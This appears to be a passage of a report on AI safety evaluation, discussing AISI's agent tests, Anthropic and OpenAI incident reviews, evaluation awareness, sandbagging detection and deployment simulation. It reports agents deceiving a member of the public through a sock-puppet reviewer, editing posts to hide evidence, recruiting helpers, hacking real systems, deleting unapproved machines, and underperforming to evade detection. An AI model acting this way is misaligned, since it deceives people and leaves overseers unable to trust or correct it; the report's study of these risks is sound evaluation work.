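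AISI searched all the transcripts with automatic tools, and its experts analysed them by hand. They counted 19 distinct actions outside the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 |

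The number of runs is a more reliable measure than the number of actions. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which another reviewer might have counted as 12 actions or 30.

AISI designed the test and decided for itself, after the fact, which actions were unsanctioned. It hadn't told the agents to avoid the open internet or manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* argues that incidents of this kind need separate assessment, because evaluators sometimes gave the agents internet access on purpose or wrote very vague prompts.

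That is a fair objection to treating the 10 runs as escapes, and it makes the borderline cases hard to classify. It is much weaker for the worst case, since a task set on a simulated network doesn't authorise an agent to deceive a stranger. Some agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI plans an independent review by METR, which would give a second opinion on the classifications.

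### Why the record counts for more than the agent's account

In the most serious case, a member of the public warned that the agent's code was harmful. The agent denied this, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and back up the denial. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces part of the exchange from AISI's technical paper. Someone who read only the public conversation would have seen one accusation and two denials. The submitted code and the log of the agent's actions showed what had happened.

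An agent's private reasoning can be misleading too. Anthropic (2026) investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic at first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement and conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

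A comparison helped change Anthropic's mind. Its researchers showed the tool results from the Mythos 5 incident one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also tested an automatic monitor that reads models' reasoning, but it missed this incident because it treated the claim that nothing was real as true.

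Side effects show that an agent acted on a real system, but not whether it knew the system was real, and AISI describes its own evidence on this as mixed. Evaluators can count harms without settling this question, but they need the answer to predict what the agent will do elsewhere.

### What a clean test can rule out

The overall rate of 8.2% reflects AISI's mix of models more than the behaviour of any one model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, its rate would imply about 25 with unsanctioned actions.

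Nor does the clean record of the other five models show that they are safer. They had about nine runs each on average. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*.

For nine runs, the bound is 28%, which is higher than the rate measured for Mythos 5. For 300 clean runs, it is about 1%. The next table shows how little a test of 300 runs can reveal about rarer harms.

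| True rate per run | Chance that 300 runs show at least one case | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | about 3 million |

A harm that occurs in 0.01% of runs would probably not appear in 300 test runs, but it would happen about 100 times a day if customers started a million runs a day. Running 30,000 tests is hard when each one is long. The runs in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

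These bounds assume that runs are independent, but AISI's runs were not. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Repeated runs of a single task can also be nearly identical. In the extreme case, where 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks and all attempts at a task have the same outcome, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

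Adding runs in which nothing could go wrong doesn't help either. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and sent 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude. It found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as severe. The resulting rate of about 1.5 runs per 100 million is almost meaningless, because most of the transcripts were not hacking exercises with an accidental internet connection. A useful rate would divide by the number of runs in which the agent had a comparable opportunity, which can't be determined from Anthropic's total.

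An evaluator can see rare behaviour sooner by making the task harder or removing some safeguards. AISI's setup did both, partly by accident. The result is good evidence that a model is capable of the behaviour, but the measured rate is a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary customers' use.

### What the developers had reported about the same models

Anthropic's June 2026 system card placed Mythos 5's behaviour roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. Anthropic also warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. The warning fits what AISI found a month later, but readers couldn't tell from the word "sometimes" whether such actions were common or extremely rare.

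OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what the user intended in coding work more often than GPT-5.5, though the absolute rates remain low. One test places a user's own changes in the way of a task and checks whether the agent overwrites them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for leaving them alone, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. Both scored 0.44 when the agent also had to finish the task correctly.

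These figures are not directly comparable because AISI's agents had live internet access, no cyber classifiers and a goal that required hacking, while OpenAI's test concerned overwritten files.

The units differ as well. In the card for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that one class of incident occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent produces a great many in one run. The Mythos 5 run that Anthropic investigated contained 1,881 actions. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in the run would be

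1 − 0.9999^1,881 = 17%.

That is close to the 21% AISI measured for Mythos 5, but only by coincidence, since the models, tasks and kinds of incident all differ and harmful actions tend to cluster. Still, a rate that seems negligible per response can be large per job, so a customer who hands over day-long jobs should ask for the per-job rate.

Mythos 5 behaved inconsistently across hacking exercises. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, no model tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. In AISI's runs, an agent built on Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless, and another recruited helpers. One possible reason for the difference is that a person had publicly challenged the agent in AISI's case, so it had something to cover up.

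Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 had ranked above most of its predecessors in the earlier audit, which predicted its conduct in this situation poorly.

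### Measuring evaluation awareness

A test may also fail to predict how a model behaves in use because the model recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure this evaluation awareness by counting how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

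The 2026 figures don't show a consistent trend. Forkast reports that Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, according to the model's card. The evaluators used different tests, so the 16% and the 20.6% can't be compared.

The rate may have fallen because GPT-5.6 Sol recognises fewer tests than GPT-5.5, or because it recognises as many but mentions them less often. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it recognised a test, so the counts are probably too low by an unknown amount.

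If a model gets better at recognising tests, its measured conduct can improve while its conduct in real work stays the same. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of jobs it believes are real and in 1% of jobs it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the tests, its measured rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%. If a later version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.4%. The evaluator would report that misconduct had more than halved, although the rate in real work stayed at 5%.

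Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. A model may misbehave because it thinks that nobody will get hurt, as some agents did with refunds in Vending-Bench. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that it was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from the 30% figure.

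### Changing the evidence in front of the model

Anthropic tested more directly whether awareness affects conduct, which counting remarks can't show. It stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence the model had just seen, and let the model continue many times. Another model then graded what Mythos 5 did.

Just before the model committed to its harmful plan, Anthropic's researchers added technical signs that the system was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

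When told plainly that it was on the public internet, Mythos 5 always dropped its original route to the plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The effect of a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder.

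Different models may also respond differently to recognising that a target is real and to recognising that they lack permission to attack it. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

All of these continuations began from transcripts in which the model was already well into its task, so they partly measure its tendency to carry on. Anthropic's edits may also have looked artificial. The results still cast doubt on the assumption that a model which writes "this is a simulation" would have behaved well if it had believed the situation was real.

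### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is especially worrying in tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score can clear a model for release. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reviews several attempts to detect it.

Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Increasing the noise makes an honest model steadily worse but can improve a model that is holding back, apparently because the noise disrupts the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability. When the researchers instructed models to underperform, noise significantly raised the score in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. They also trained two models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Noise raised these models' scores when the password was absent but made no appreciable difference when it was present, as one would expect if noise reveals hidden ability.

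There is less evidence on models that were not told to sandbag. In one setting, Mistral Large was told to do its best but came across a note that gave it a reason to score badly. The right amount of noise raised its accuracy to about 1.5 times its level without noise. This result comes from only one model, and Tice and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker on harder benchmarks.

Li and colleagues had a monitor read each model's reasoning and answers. Among successful sandbagging attempts, the monitor wrongly approved 2% to 6% when the models hadn't been told about it and 16% to 36% when they had. The monitor still caught most attempts by models that had been told, but a detection rate measured only on models that hadn't will be too high for those that had.

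The researchers in these studies knew which models were holding back because they had arranged it, but nobody knows whether a newly released model is doing so. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, and how reassuring that is depends on how much sandbagging the monitoring would have caught.

### False claims of ability and of inability

Mahran's paper also contains a proof, published in October 2026, that testing a model's claims about itself works in only one direction. Suppose a model claims it can tell sound code from code with a certain security flaw. An evaluator who knows which is which shows the model one sample of each. If the samples look the same to the model, it has to treat them alike, so it gets one of them wrong.

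If the model guesses, calling such samples flawed with probability λ, its chance of getting both right is λ(1 − λ), which is at most 1/4. Its chance of getting ten such rounds right is at most (1/4)¹⁰, or less than one in a million, so a fairly short test is enough to expose a false claim of ability.

A model that can detect the flaw in the code can give exactly the answers that a model without the ability would give, and then no question about the code will distinguish the two. Mahran proves this for any pair of inputs and concludes that a safety argument that relies on behavioural tests alone to show that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated.

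The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model's reply depends only on how it perceives the current input. An agent that remembers earlier questions falls outside the proof.
- The model either perceives a difference or doesn't. Real models often half-notice things, and Mahran leaves open whether the result extends to them.
- To refute a false claim of ability, the evaluator must try the right pair of inputs and be able to tell them apart.
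- To hide an ability perfectly, the model must be able to work out how a weaker model would answer. The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, not that any real model can produce one.
- The model stays the same throughout the test.

The proof also covers only the ability to tell things apart. A model might spot the flaw and still be unable to repair it.

Further training breaks the last assumption, and in experiments it often exposes the false claim of inability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless they received a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues found that better prompts were enough to recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for one model on a programming task. Mahran treats fine-tuning as producing a different model, so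 the proof still holds, but its practical implications are narrower. An evaluator who is allowed to retrain the model can refute some false claims of inability that can't be refuted by questioning alone.

Training may teach an ability rather than reveal it, although a handful of examples is unlikely to teach a hard skill from nothing. The evaluator also can't be sure that an ability is absent just because training fails to reveal it. Researchers deliberately hid the abilities in these experiments, and abilities that a model had learned to hide by itself might be harder to reveal.

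Tests of conduct have a similar problem. AISI's runs show that Mythos 5 sometimes deceives strangers, but a clean set of runs from a later model wouldn't prove that it never does. METR worries that a better-behaved successor to GPT-5.6 Sol may only have learned to avoid detection. It holds that ordinary testing before release can't settle this, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

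Mahran's analysis does support having evaluators check several sources of evidence against one another, because a model that controls one source can then hide only what the others also miss. A log the model can't write to adds independent evidence, unlike the model's own explanation of its actions. The network alarm that alerted AISI was independent in this way, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident had been able to fake part of the record.

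### Building tests from real use

If models behave differently in tests, an evaluator can build the test from real conversations. OpenAI calls its method *deployment simulation*. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. An automatic labeller then checked the new replies for violations. Transformer explains that the usual tests rely on tricky prompts written by experts, while this method is supposed to show how the model will act after release. Real conversations also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

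OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the results with what the model had done. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would typically be estimated as about 12 or 8. The larger errors were in the rarer categories, and OpenAI considers them mostly consistent with noise.

The simulation predicted about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. Only two categories changed significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 10% and did not correct for testing many categories. In ten categories with no real change, that threshold would produce one false alarm on average.

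Labelling errors matter a lot at such low rates. OpenAI's estimate for harassment is 8.6 per 100,000 replies, and a labeller that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add 10 per 100,000. OpenAI therefore compares one simulation with another, which roughly cancels errors of this kind and makes the comparison more trustworthy than either rate.

The method also picked up unauthorised actions when OpenAI ran it on its employees' use of its models. In one case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and shut down the work running on them. A test designer would be unlikely to anticipate this mistake.

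A good match on past data doesn't show that the method can forecast. OpenAI made predictions for GPT-5.5 before its release, but later changed the method so much that it couldn't fairly compare them with the outcome. The ChatGPT sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data, leaves out conversations with images or audio, and reflects what people asked the previous model. Users may give a more capable model longer and riskier tasks. Replacing one reply also can't show what an agent would do over the next thousand steps, and AISI's agents went wrong during long runs of this kind.

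Ordinary conversations would also not have contained the situation in AISI's test, which combined a hacking task that looked impossible, an open internet connection and no filters. Anthropic has added an exercise of that type to its pre-release checks, and it says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem. Until someone solves it, evaluators who want to know about rare misconduct have to keep counting cases after release.
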